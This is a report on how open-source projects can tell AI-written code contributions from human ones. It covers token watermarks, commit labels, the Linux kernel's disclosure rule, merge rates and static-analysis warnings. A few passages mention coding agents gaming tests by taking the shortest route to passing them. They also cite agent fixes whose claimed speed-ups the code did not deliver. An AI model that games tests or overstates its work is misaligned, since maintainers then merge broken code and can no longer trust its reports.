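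Adding unflagged pull requests wouldn't solve the problem unless researchers could establish who wrote them. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, searched a public sample of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human-authored for bot accounts and the names of AI tools. After confirming the matches by hand, they removed 1,044 mislabelled requests, nearly one in six. Another check of the same sample looked only for explicit signs of coding agents and found them in 5% of requests. Neither check could detect AI-written requests that left no trace, which are the ones a maintainer would have to recognise unaided.

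## Watermarks, commit labels and disclosure by contributors

Detectors and suspicious maintainers try to infer a contribution's origin after the code is written, but providers, coding agents and contributors can record it at the time. A model's provider can hide a statistical pattern in the output, a coding agent can label its commits, and a contributor can say that AI helped. Such a record is usually better evidence of origin than the code's style, but someone has to add it.

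### How a token watermark works

Many watermarks for code build on KGW, a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Entropy*, describe the procedure. Before an LLM writes each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. KGW changes the scores just before the model chooses:

1. It combines a secret key with the previous token to produce a number.
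2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary, seemingly at random, into a green list and a red list.
3. It adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model chooses a token as usual, and the process starts again with new lists.

The result looks like ordinary code. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists, count the green tokens and test whether there are too many:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

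Here T is the number of tokens checked, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Code without the watermark should have about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that number, so z is how many standard deviations g is above γT.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the watermark makes about 72% of the tokens green:

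| Code | Tokens (T) | Green tokens (g) | Expected by chance | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line page fix | 12 | 9 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Short function | 50 | 36 | 25 | 3.1 |
| Longer file | 200 | 144 | 100 | 6.2 |

A threshold of 2.33 allows about 1% false positives. The function and the file easily exceed it, but the page fix doesn't, because nine or more green tokens out of 12 would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

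In principle, this test is fairer than a detector that has learned what AI code looks like. A person who writes tidy, conventional code doesn't know the key, so they have no tendency to choose green tokens. But the calculation assumes that each token's colour is independent of the others, and code is repetitive. The same pair of tokens always gets the same colour, so if a common pair happens to be green, a human-written file that uses it ten times gets ten green tokens from one coincidence.

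### Why predictable code carries little signal

The bonus has an effect only where the model has more than one likely option. If a green name and a red name are equally likely, a bonus of 2 raises the green name's chance from 50% to 88%.

Gu and colleagues give the example of `import numpy as`, which Python programmers almost always finish with `np`. Suppose the model gives `np` a probability of 99.9%, and `np` is red. With a bonus of 2, the model still writes `np` about 99.3% of the time, so a weak watermark is hard to detect in code this predictable. A stronger bonus of 8 would make the model write something else about three times in four, and any later line that used `np` would then fail.

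SWEET, a method that Lee and colleagues published in 2024, adds the bonus only where the entropy, or the model's uncertainty about the next token, is above a threshold. The detector counts only the tokens at those positions.

Suppose a 200-token program has 40 uncertain tokens, 35 of them green, and 160 predictable tokens, 80 of them green by chance. Counting all the tokens gives 115 green out of 200 and a z-score of 2.1, which is below the 1% threshold. Counting only the uncertain tokens gives 35 green out of 40 and a z-score of 4.7. Both counts are 15 green tokens above what chance predicts, but the second leaves out the chance variation from the predictable tokens.

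The drawback is that detection requires identifying which tokens were uncertain, which takes the original model or a good substitute. Gu and colleagues instead trained a small network to predict the uncertainty. It has 130 million parameters, compared with 15.5 billion for StarCoder, the model they were watermarking.

### How well recent designs work

Gu and colleagues compared these methods on HumanEval, the set of Python exercises mentioned earlier. They measured how many problems the model solved at its first attempt and how much watermarked code each detector caught with under 5% false positives:

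| Method | Problems solved | Watermarked code caught |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 33% | – |
| KGW | 25% | 65% |
| SWEET | 30% | 79% |
| Gu and colleagues' method | 29% | 79% |

Watermarking with KGW reduced the model's correct solutions by about a quarter, and SWEET reduced them by about a tenth. On a second set of exercises, SWEET again reduced correct solutions less than KGW, but it detected 54% of the code compared with KGW's 72%. Detectors that did not use a watermark had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.55 on HumanEval, while SWEET reached 0.94.

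However, some of the signal may not be in the code. Lin, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *CODE ACROSTIC*, tested a different model on the same exercises. SWEET detected 87% of the model's full replies, which included comments and explanations, but only 16% when the researchers examined the code alone. A project receives the code and perhaps some comments, not the whole reply, so the lower figure is probably closer to what a maintainer would see.

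Lin and colleagues' own method prepares a list of tokens that many different tokens can follow, and adds the watermark only after tokens on that list. It detected 35% of samples from the code alone, about twice as many as SWEET, and lowered the share of problems solved from 53% to 51%.

Yu, Liu and Li (2026), in *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals*, use the programming language's grammar to set the bonus their watermark gives each token. Tokens that would break the syntax get no bonus, and names and values get twice as much as keywords and punctuation, because the model has more freedom in choosing them. The researchers varied the strength of each watermark and averaged the detector's F1 over a shared range of code quality. On Python exercises, their method averaged 0.74 to 0.88 and beat six others in every test, though once by only 0.811 to 0.805. It made the model about 14% slower.

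These F1 scores are hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues report limiting false positives to 1%. Under that limit, a detector that caught 20% of watermarked code would have an F1 of about 0.33 on a balanced test. But the weakest methods all score about 0.67, the same as a detector that flags every sample. The ranking may still hold, but the scores may not show how the methods would perform under a strict limit.

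A watermark can also be added to finished code. *MATRIX* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores a hidden message in the choice of variable names and of equivalent ways to write the same thing, such as a loop or a one-line list expression. The message includes some redundancy so that the detector can correct errors. In tests on Python code, detection was 99.2% accurate on average, and at most 0.14% of programs stopped working. But the method needs enough places where the code could have been written differently, which a one-line fix may not have.

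The tests of token watermarks used fairly small open models, not the agents that people now use for most serious work. Later editing can also weaken a watermark. A project would need a key or a checking service from each provider, and it still couldn't identify code from models without a watermark. Even a perfect watermark would not distinguish the supervised agent's page fix from the unread one, because both contain the model's text.

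### Commit trailers, bot accounts and editor logs

A commit trailer is a line in a standard format at the end of a commit message, such as `Co-authored-by:` followed by a name. Some coding agents add one automatically. Trailers are easy to search for and stay in the project's history, but a contributor can delete one before submitting the change, and a maintainer who applies an emailed patch can also edit the message.

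An agent may also have its own account on a code-hosting site. AIDev, a public dataset of agent pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan introduced in 2025, covers five agents. Two of them, Devin and GitHub's Copilot agent, open pull requests from bot accounts, so anyone can see that an agent sent them. The other three, Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, normally act under the user's name. The researchers identified Codex and Cursor requests by branch names that begin with the tool's name, and Claude Code requests by the signature the tool adds. Agent work without these traces would look like the user's own, so the dataset can't show how much of it there is.

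Editor logs, such as the byte-by-byte records that Tran and colleagues used at Google, can be far more detailed. A company can keep such logs because all its programmers use its tools. Open-source contributors choose their own editors, and a project has no access to any logs those editors keep.

| Record | What it shows | Who can leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | A particular model probably produced some of the text | Whoever runs the model |
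| Commit trailer | A person or tool reported AI help | The contributor, or a maintainer who edits the message |
| Bot account | An agent opened the request | A user who submits the agent's work personally |
| Editor log | Which text AI inserted in that editor | Whoever controls the editor |
| Contributor's statement | What the contributor chose to report | The contributor |

### The Linux kernel's label

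Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have tried a compulsory trailer, a line at the end of the commit message. They agreed at a 2025 summit that contributors should disclose the AI tools they use. The resulting rule came out with Linux 7.0, as It's FOSS reported in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

According to *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation, a contribution made with AI help should include the line `Assisted-by: LLM`. Contributors can add the names of specialised analysis tools but shouldn't list basic ones such as editors. AI agents must not add the `Signed-off-by` line, which a person uses to certify that they have the right to submit the code. That person must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

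The label used to name the agent and the exact model. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* removed these details in July, arguing that they gave AI companies free advertising and maintainers little useful information. A project that keeps only "LLM" can no longer tell from the label whether one model's patches need more repairs than another's.

Brauner's change started a wider argument on the mailing list about whether the label was useful. Vlastimil Babka, a kernel developer, wrote that nobody could enforce the rule, because people can deny using an LLM and there is no definite proof. Another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping the requirement because not everyone followed it and its purpose was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that the label was already useful for many patches. He said that if he suspected someone had left it out, he could ask them,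 and they would be responsible if they lied.

Another participant asked how much LLM help should require the label. A patch that an LLM wrote entirely from one prompt would carry the same label as an LLM-written patch that the contributor had carefully reviewed, although a maintainer might want to review the two very differently.

By October, the developer Sasha Levin was proposing to remove the requirement, and Kroah-Hartman had come to agree. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) gives the figures behind the proposal. About 10% of 18,533 commits in preparation for Linux 7.3 had the label, but developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the label out deliberately. As of 16 October, the project hadn't adopted the change.

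Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. They suggested that contributors use the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, to explain what the LLM did. The commit itself would no longer carry a label. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that, without the label, it would be hard to find out later whether defects came from LLM-generated code.

### How often contributors disclose AI use

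Raskin and colleagues checked for disclosure in 1,779 of the pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop. Contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9% of them and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. They never disclosed it in the remaining 84.5%. Leaving out the two projects with the most flagged requests changed these shares by less than 2.2 percentage points.

The 1.6% doesn't show how honestly people answer, because the study doesn't report how many were asked. The 13.9% also doesn't apply to AI-assisted contributions in general. Some maintainers flagged requests because the contributor hadn't disclosed AI use, which would make disclosure look rarer than it is. Some flagged requests may also have been human-written, with nothing to disclose. If one in ten were, the overall disclosure rate among the rest would be about 17% instead of 15.5%.

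In September and October 2024, Kashif, Liang and Tahir surveyed 111 developers who used AI-generated code (*On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code*, 2025). Of these, 13.5% said they always declared that the code was AI-generated, 63.1% said they sometimes did and 23.4% said they never did. The sample probably leans towards people who disclose, because the researchers invited people who had contributed to projects where such declarations had already been found.

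The researchers found these projects by searching GitHub for comments such as "generated by GitHub Copilot", which turned up 613 files in 586 projects. About 70% of the comments covered a particular piece of code, such as a function, and the rest covered a whole file. About a third gave context such as the prompt, the date or a link to the conversation. In 8% of the comments, developers mentioned their own changes or tests, and in 10% they warned that the code might contain errors or need more work. These notes could help a reviewer more than knowing only that AI was involved.

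The search could find only declared code, so it doesn't show how often people use AI without declaring it. The survey suggests why some don't declare it. Thirteen developers said they changed AI code so much that it became their own work, and another 13 thought a declaration was unnecessary. One of them compared it to declaring the use of a spell-checker. Among developers who did declare AI code, the most common reason was to be able to find it again for review and debugging.

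If people who rework AI code tend not to declare it, labelled contributions will include too little expert-assisted code and could have more defects than AI-assisted code as a whole. They could instead have fewer defects if careless contributors are the ones who ignore the disclosure rule, as many people who submitted flagged pull requests may have done.

### What a missing label means

A watermark, commit trailer or bot account is good evidence that AI was involved, although it doesn't show how much AI contributed. The lack of a mark is much weaker evidence that a person wrote the code.

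A missing label is weaker evidence of a commit's origin than a label is, as the kernel's figures show. Suppose AI helped with 30% of the kernel's commits, and the 10% labelled as AI-assisted were all labelled correctly. AI would then have helped with 20 of every 90 unlabelled commits, or 22%. If AI had helped with half of all commits, the share would be 44%.

Missing labels can also make a real difference in quality look smaller in research that treats unlabelled code as human-written, even if every existing label is correct. Suppose 20% of AI-assisted commits introduce a defect and 10% of the others do. If 22% of the unlabelled commits are AI-assisted, about 12% of the unlabelled commits will introduce a defect, and the difference between labelled and unlabelled commits will be about eight percentage points instead of ten.

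### Whether penalties discourage disclosure

A contributor who expects a harsher review for disclosing AI use has a reason not to disclose it. Many practitioners told Rahman, Alam and colleagues that they trusted AI-authored pull requests less, but their answers don't show how contributors respond to that distrust.

There is little direct evidence that contributors hide AI use to avoid a penalty. In Kashif and colleagues' survey, only six people gave reasons for not declaring AI use other than heavy editing or seeing no need to. Those reasons ranged from laziness to employers who discouraged AI-generated code. But people who hide AI use because they fear rejection may not admit it in a survey. Neither this survey nor Raskin and colleagues' study compared disclosure under strict and lenient rules.

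The kernel's experience suggests that penalties aren't the only reason contributors don't disclose AI use. The project accepts AI-assisted patches, but many contributors left out the label, some because they had never heard of it. In March 2026, Corbet, in *[PATCH] docs*, pointed out that the kernel's main guide to submitting patches didn't mention the requirement, and he added a short note about it.

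A ban on AI-written code gives contributors who use AI the strongest reason not to disclose it. If a project allows AI with disclosure, a contributor who discloses may face a slower review but can still get the change accepted. Under a ban, the contributor can get it accepted only by not disclosing. People who respect the ban won't send AI code, so the project will learn about AI use mainly from contributors who haven't read the rule.

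## How origin relates to acceptance in code review

Software projects merge most of the pull requests that coding agents write, but at a slightly lower rate than those that people write. The difference is too small to make origin a useful predictor of whether a request will be merged. Merge rates vary much more with the agent, the project and whether the submitter can merge their own work.

### Merge rates for agents and people

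The merge rate is the share of closed pull requests that a project accepts. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, calculated it from AIDev, a public dataset of agent pull requests that also includes a sample of human ones. Projects merged 76.8% of 31,268 agent requests and 82.8% of 6,135 human requests. The requests date from December 2024 to July 2025.

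The agents differ from one another far more than that. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, report these results for the same collection of agent requests:

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |
| All five agents | 33,596 | 71.5% |

The overall merge rate is lower than Pham and Ghaleb's because it counts requests that were still open, 6.9% of the total, as unmerged. It also depends heavily on Codex, which wrote nearly two-thirds of the requests. Projects merged about 51% of the other four agents' requests, so a dataset with less Codex work would have shown a much wider gap between agents and people.

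Part of Copilot's low figure comes from its unusually large number of open requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* covers 9,799 closed requests in popular projects (at least 500 GitHub stars) and leaves out those that only bots had reviewed. In that sample, the merge rates were 71% for Codex, 59% for Copilot and 54% for Devin. The spread among the three agents is smaller, but still nearly three times the gap between agents and people.

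### What refusing all agent work would achieve

Suppose a project receives 1,000 pull requests from agents and 1,000 from people, and would merge them at the rates that Pham and Ghaleb found:

| Source | Merged | Closed without merging |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 768 | 232 |
| People | 828 | 172 |

Refusing all agent work would stop 232 requests that would have failed, or 57% of all failures, but also 768 that the project would have merged. The other 828 successful requests, or 52% of all successes, would still get through.

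Balanced accuracy, the average of these two shares (57% and 52%), is about 0.55, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect rule scores 1.

The project would have half as many requests to review, but the failure rate would drop only from 20% to 17%. Refusing 1,000 requests at random would save about as much reviewing. If agents had written only one request in ten, the rule would stop just 13% of the failures, and its balanced accuracy would be about 0.52.

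The 232 failures are not all due to bad code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* describes a manual check of 353 rejected agent pull requests. Only 35.7% showed a clear technical failure, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. If the same shares applied here, about 83 of the 232 would have a clear technical fault. Counting every unexplained rejection as bad code would raise that to about 160.

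Automatic checks are an easier source of evidence than origin, because a maintainer can see which checks failed without finding out who wrote the code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that each additional failed check lowers the odds of a project merging an agent's pull request by about 15%. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, the odds of a merge are about 4.8 to 1 for people and 3.3 to 1 for agents, a difference slightly larger than the effect of two failed checks.

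### People who merge their own work

In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that best predict whether a project merges a pull request. They sorted 64 features of the human and agent requests in AIDev into six groups, then fitted one statistical model to the human requests and another to the agent requests. They measured each group's importance by how much explanatory power a model lost when they removed that group.

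The submitter's attributes, such as their followers and how many reviews they had done before, accounted for 69% of the explanatory power for human requests and 76% for agent ones. Reviews and discussion were the next most important group, with 7% and 5%.

This result largely reflects one feature, whether the submitter also merged the request, so it is weak evidence that skilled or trusted people get their work accepted whether or not they use an agent. Submitters merged their own work in 57.6% of the merged human requests and 77.5% of the merged agent ones. In the models, this feature multiplied the odds of a merge by about 219 for human requests and 5,419 for agent requests. Such large multipliers suggest that the feature partly restates the outcome, since only a merged request has somebody who merged it.

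People with permission to merge usually know the project well, so their skill may still contribute, but the model can't separate its effect from that of being able to approve their own work. Self-merging also probably raises the merge rate more for agents than for humans. If so, the six-point gap understates the difference in how independent reviewers treat agent and human contributions.

Self-merging helps explain why acceptance rates differ so much between agents. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from bot accounts, so someone else has to merge them, but a person who uses Codex, Cursor or Claude Code may own the project and merge the agent's work themselves.

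In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) checked who merged 1,262 pull requests from AI agents that were meant to make software faster or use fewer resources. Users had merged their own agent's work in 81% of the merged requests from Codex, 84% from Claude Code and 95% from Cursor. Projects accepted 73% of closed requests from Codex and the same share from Claude Code, compared with 50% from Copilot and 30% from Devin. Cursor's acceptance rate was only 42%, so the type of account doesn't fully explain the differences.

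Acceptance also varied with the contributor's existing ties to the project. Projects accepted 77% of the fixes from owners' accounts, but only three of 48 from accounts with no recorded association with the project. Most merged agent work is therefore weak evidence of how projects would treat an agent-written patch from a stranger, the usual target of an origin rule.

### Differences between projects

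Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, measured how much the time taken to merge or close a request depends on the repository. In Russo's example, three requests in one repository take 1, 2 and 4 hours to resolve, and three in another take 20, 40 and 80 hours. Most of this variation is between the repositories rather than within them.

For real agent requests, about two-fifths of the variation was between repositories, after allowing for the agent, the size and type of the change, and repository features such as popularity, programming language and age.

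Russo then compared 10,623 agent requests with 36,102 human ones in the same 280 repositories. How repositories handled requests varied 1.76 times as much for agent work as for human work. For waits of several hours, a repository one standard deviation slower than average took about 2.8 times as long as average to resolve agent requests and 2.2 times as long to resolve human ones.

A quick decision isn't necessarily favourable, but rejections followed the same pattern. Repositories' likelihood of rejecting a request varied about 2.4 times as much for agent work as for human work.

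The reason for this difference is unclear. One possibility is that some projects' owners run agents and approve the results themselves, while other projects receive agent work from outsiders. Russo tested this using the role of the person who started the agent, where it was known, but that role explained little of the difference. The effect of written rules on AI couldn't be tested properly because only seven of 316 repositories had such rules in force when an agent's request arrived.

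A project's history helps predict acceptance, though. Qi and colleagues found that acceptance ranged from 33% in projects that had merged the smallest shares of their earlier agent requests to 84% in those that had merged the largest.

Differences between projects can change which agent seems best. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, studied 9,428 pull requests by AI agents in popular Python projects up to November 2025. Projects merged about 90% of Codex's requests and less than 80% of Claude Code's. Adjusting for the repository and the stage of the project's work with agents reversed that order, with estimates of 73.5% for Codex and 84.3% for Claude Code, although chance could explain this difference. Devin was still last, at 43.0%. The human merge rate was about 85%, but that figure was not adjusted in the same way.

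### The same people with and without an agent

Comparing the same person's work with and without an agent removes many of these differences. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, did this for people who used Claude Code in its first two months, from late February to the end of April 2025. They matched 567 pull requests that carried the tool's signature with 567 unsigned ones by the same people in the same 157 projects.

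| | With Claude Code | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Typical time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Merged requests that needed no further changes | 54.9% | 58.5% |

The same people submitted both groups of requests, so the seven-point gap can't be due to agents having less capable or less trusted users. It could still be due to the work they gave the agent. In a sample of the merged requests, 40% of those made with Claude Code had more than one purpose, compared with 12% of the others. The agent's requests also typically added twice as many lines, 48 compared with 24. To find enough matches, the researchers included some unsigned requests from up to ten months earlier, when the projects may have had different needs.

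The rejections are weak evidence about the quality of the code. Of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests, 59 had no explanation. Eleven were rejected because the project had chosen another solution, and contributors had opened five only to run automatic checks. Four had a stated technical fault. One contributor withdrew their request because they weren't confident in Claude's code.

In this sample, refusing everything made with Claude Code would have prevented 92 failures but also blocked 475 merges. The balanced accuracy is 0.58, only slightly better than in the wider comparison.

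### Whether merged code is good code

Using merge rates to compare quality assumes that somebody judged the code before merging it. However, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), an earlier study found no record of human review for 61.4% of agent pull requests. Russo found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening.

In Russo's comparison of the same repositories, 9.6% of agent pull requests were merged within two minutes without any review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. A merge this fast isn't an independent judgement of the code, but it doesn't prove carelessness either, because the user may have checked the code beforehand.

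Qi and colleagues describe a case in which nobody noticed that a fix didn't work. Codex wrote a 19-line change to wavesurfer.js, a library that draws sound waves. The change was meant to store the sound's frequency data so that the program wouldn't recalculate it every time the user zoomed in. The project's owner merged it four minutes later without comment, so a study of merge rates would count it as a success. However, the new code never stored the data, and the program kept recalculating it for decoded audio.

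The researchers also rebuilt and timed 30 merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three gave a smaller one, and nine gave no significant improvement or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed what the program did for some inputs that its tests didn't cover. The researchers chose fixes they could run in isolation, so these proportions may not apply to other merged code.

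They also ran 23 rejected fixes in a simpler test. Six achieved at least half the claimed speed-up, or a clear speed-up if no figure was given. The two tests are too different to compare their success rates directly, but they show that projects merged some fixes that didn't work and rejected some that did.

The choice of projects also affects the merge rates. Yoshioka and colleagues point out that AIDev doesn't include projects that prohibit AI-generated pull requests. Maintainers who accept agent work may have had better experiences with it or may be less strict, so the rates could be too high for projects in general. Adding projects with bans wouldn't help, because they might reject pull requests solely for being AI-generated.

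The "human" requests are another weak point, since Duma and colleagues found signs of AI tools or bots in nearly one in six of those in AIDev. If projects merged the flagged requests at the agents' rate of 76.8%, the rate for the remaining human requests would be about 84%, and the gap would grow from six points to seven. Excluding requests with undetected AI use could widen the gap further, or narrow it if experts had checked that work unusually well.

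### Newer pull requests

Most of these figures describe agents from late 2024 and the first half of 2025. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers a later period, from January 2025 to May 2026, but only for infrastructure code, which sets up servers, networks and access permissions. The researchers collected about 349,000 requests that changed such code and searched each one, including its individual commits, for signs of an agent.

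They separated requests that openly came from an agent from those where only the commits contained a trace of one. A request counted as openly from an agent if it came from the agent's own account or carried the agent's signature.

| Source | Merge rate | Difference from human requests in the same project |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78.9% | – |
| Agent, openly identified | 76.3% | −10.4 points |
| Agent, traces only in commits | 87.4% | −4.0 points |

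The last column also adjusts for the size of the change, the infrastructure tool and the month. Agents with traces only in their commits had their requests merged more often than people did overall, but less often than people within the same project. This can happen because these agents worked more often in projects that merge nearly everything. Projects that received this kind of agent work merged 86.2% of human requests, while other projects merged 75.6%.

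Suppose one project merges 95% of requests from people and 91% of those from agents, while a stricter project merges 70% and 66%. If 90% of agent requests go to the first project and human requests are split evenly between the two, the overall merge rates are 88.5% for agents and 82.5% for people. The agents' overall rate is six points higher even though their rate is four points lower in each project.

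Older automation can also distort the comparison. Simple bots that update software components opened nearly a third of the requests, and projects merged only 51.8% of those, mostly because a newer update had replaced the old one. If Barrak and colleagues had counted these bots as people, the "human" merge rate would have been about 69%, and both kinds of agent work would have seemed better than human work.

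The rates for individual agents suggest that the ten-point deficit for openly identified agents has more to do with who submits the request than with maintainers penalising disclosure of AI use. Projects merged 86.6% of requests containing Copilot's work when a developer submitted them, but 70.3% when Copilot opened the request itself. Claude Code normally works through the user's account whether or not it is openly identified, and its rate was between 88% and 90% in both cases. A developer who submits an agent's work personally may have checked it first, or may be able to merge it. These rates aren't adjusted for the project, so they can't rule out a penalty for disclosure.

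The researchers read 60 rejected agent requests of the kinds that were accepted less often. Only four were explicitly rejected over the use of an agent, and all four had been openly identified as agent requests, but no reason for rejection was available for 27 of the 60.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) studied reviewers' comments instead of merges, using requests opened as late as September 2026. Reviewers sometimes tell a contributor about existing code elsewhere in the project, such as a function that the change could have used. Of the comments on agent requests, 6.5% contained such a reminder, and Farrag found no robust difference between agent and human requests. Farrag had expected agents to need more reminders because they may see only part of a project. However, many of the agent requests came from the accounts of developers who regularly worked on the project, and these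 developers may have supplied the knowledge that the agent lacked.

### One maintainer's experience

None of these studies measures how projects treat the work of the newest agents. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building terminal programs, gives a more recent account in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (November 2026). He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI in some way.

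He says that over the past year, AI-written fixes have gone from wrong or superficial to roughly right. The first ones he saw treated a bug's symptoms without fixing its cause. Somebody had apparently run an agent on all of SwiftTerm's open bug reports, and none of the results were worth merging. People who once would only have reported a bug now send a detailed patch, which also shows him that a real user has the problem.

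The comparison isn't quite like for like, because De Icaza found the early fixes by looking through other people's copies of the project, before anyone had started sending him AI-assisted requests. Some were probably experiments that their authors never meant to submit. He also gives no merge rate or defect count.

The patches still need work, partly because agents tend to take the shortest route to passing a test. De Icaza has both Claude and ChatGPT review each patch before he reads it line by line. He says they regularly find design faults and side effects that would take him hours to trace. If a contributor disappears after sending an important fix, he may finish it himself. SwiftTerm accepts AI-assisted work partly because he puts in this effort and is willing to pay for good models, and other maintainers may not do the same.

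He has less patience with people who paste his comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces. He writes that even an occasional contributor like this can be infuriating, and he sympathises with large projects that want to protect their volunteers. But he would rather hold contributors responsible for understanding and testing their changes than ban the tools.

The Godot game engine rejected a small bug fix from de Icaza under its AI rules after he disclosed that he had made it with AI. His team had already used the fix in production, and he submitted it as a trial for some 60 to 80 other improvements that they had built and tested. He says that teams like his now keep such patches in their own copies of the software, which AI has made easy to maintain, so Godot's other users don't get them.

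## Defects, security flaws and later repairs by origin

Merged code isn't necessarily good, so researchers have also compared the code itself, mostly by counting warnings from automatic tools. In most of these comparisons, AI-written code has more security warnings than human-written code. For ordinary defects, the result depends on the model and the programming language. Most code has no serious warnings, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so origin is a weak predictor of any one contribution's quality.

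### What static analysis counts

Most of these studies use static analysis, in which a program checks code against a list of rules without running it. The program might report an unused variable, an ignored error, or a system command that an attacker could tamper with.

Static analysis can't determine whether code does what its users want. A hurried fix that adds one to every page count is wrong, but it is valid code and breaks no general rule, so an analyser would probably report nothing. An unused parameter in a correct version of `calculate_page_count` would trigger a warning, although it wouldn't change the result.

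Warnings also vary in importance. Many concern "code smells", which are signs that code may be hard to maintain. The importance of a security warning can depend on the surrounding code. In an example from *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), GitHub Copilot wrote code that passes a fixed command to the operating system's shell. This is harmless while the command stays fixed, but an attacker could exploit the code if a later change inserted text from a user into the command.

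### The same function from a person and three models

The most direct comparisons pair each human function with AI versions of the same function. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) did this for more than 500,000 samples in Python and Java. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) added C, which brought the total to 787,562 human functions from about 34,000 GitHub projects.

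Each model received a function's description and its first line, which gives the name and inputs, and wrote the rest. The AI versions therefore have a known origin and were meant to do the same job as the human ones. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote versions in Python, Java and C. The OpenAI versions in Python and Java are by GPT-3.5 and come from the collection that Xu, Ni and colleagues built for their detector, while those in C are by the open model gpt-oss-20B.

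This table shows the share of functions with at least one warning. "Defect" covers everything from likely bugs to poor design, but not formatting or documentation.

| Warning | Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Python | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Defect | Java | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| Defect | C | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Security | Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
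| Security | Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| Security | C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's models wrote fewer defective functions than people did in Python and C, and Qwen wrote fewer in Java. DeepSeek wrote more in every language. Averaging the models hides these differences. Cotroneo and colleagues reported that AI produced about 22,000 more defective Java functions than people did, but DeepSeek accounts for the whole difference, since the other two models averaged nearly 7,000 fewer than people.

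A single rule can also distort the totals. Nearly half of the 429,247 defect warnings on human Python code came from a rule against using parts of a program marked as internal. Open-source programmers often do this deliberately. Without that rule, the human total falls to about 227,000, much closer to GPT-3.5's 185,110.

Human and AI code also tended to get different warnings. Human Java code had many warnings about complicated logic, while the models' code often had unused parameters. The AI functions were only about half as long as the human ones. Improta and colleagues think the models left out things like handling for errors and unusual cases. Nobody tested whether the functions worked, so a low warning count may partly mean that a model's code did less of what it was supposed to do.

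### Severe flaws, and why length matters

The differences are larger for the most severe security warnings. In Java, Qwen's code had 1.6 times as many of these as human-written code, GPT-3.5's had 7.3 times as many and DeepSeek's had 10.9 times as many.

In C, people had the most severe warnings, 13,565 compared with between 5,941 and 11,491 for the models. Most of the human ones concerned buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. But human C functions averaged 26 lines, while the models' averages ranged from 7 to 15. Dividing the warnings by the approximate number of lines gives a different picture:

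| Author of the C code | Severe warnings | Severe warnings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 13,565 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI (gpt-oss-20B) | 5,941 | 1.5 |
| Qwen | 6,580 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek | 11,491 | 5.8 |

Counting flaws per function is fair if both versions implement everything the function should do. If the AI version leaves something out, counting per line is fairer, and by that measure only OpenAI's model still does better than people. Qwen's count may also be too low, because 16% of its C outputs were empty or invalid and the scanner can't find flaws in those.

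### A newer model on difficult tasks

These models are old by late 2026, so Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. They used 600 tasks from a benchmark of functions that the older models had done poorly on. A task qualified if at least two models had three or more warnings each and shared at least one type of warning.

Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones, especially in Python and Java, and had about as many defect warnings (933 compared with 947). But 30.2% of Claude's functions had a security warning, compared with 22.7% of the human ones. The gap was widest in Python, where 28.0% of Claude's functions had a security warning and 7.5% had a severe one, compared with 15.5% and 1.5% of the human functions. In Java and C, about the same share of Claude's and human functions had severe warnings.

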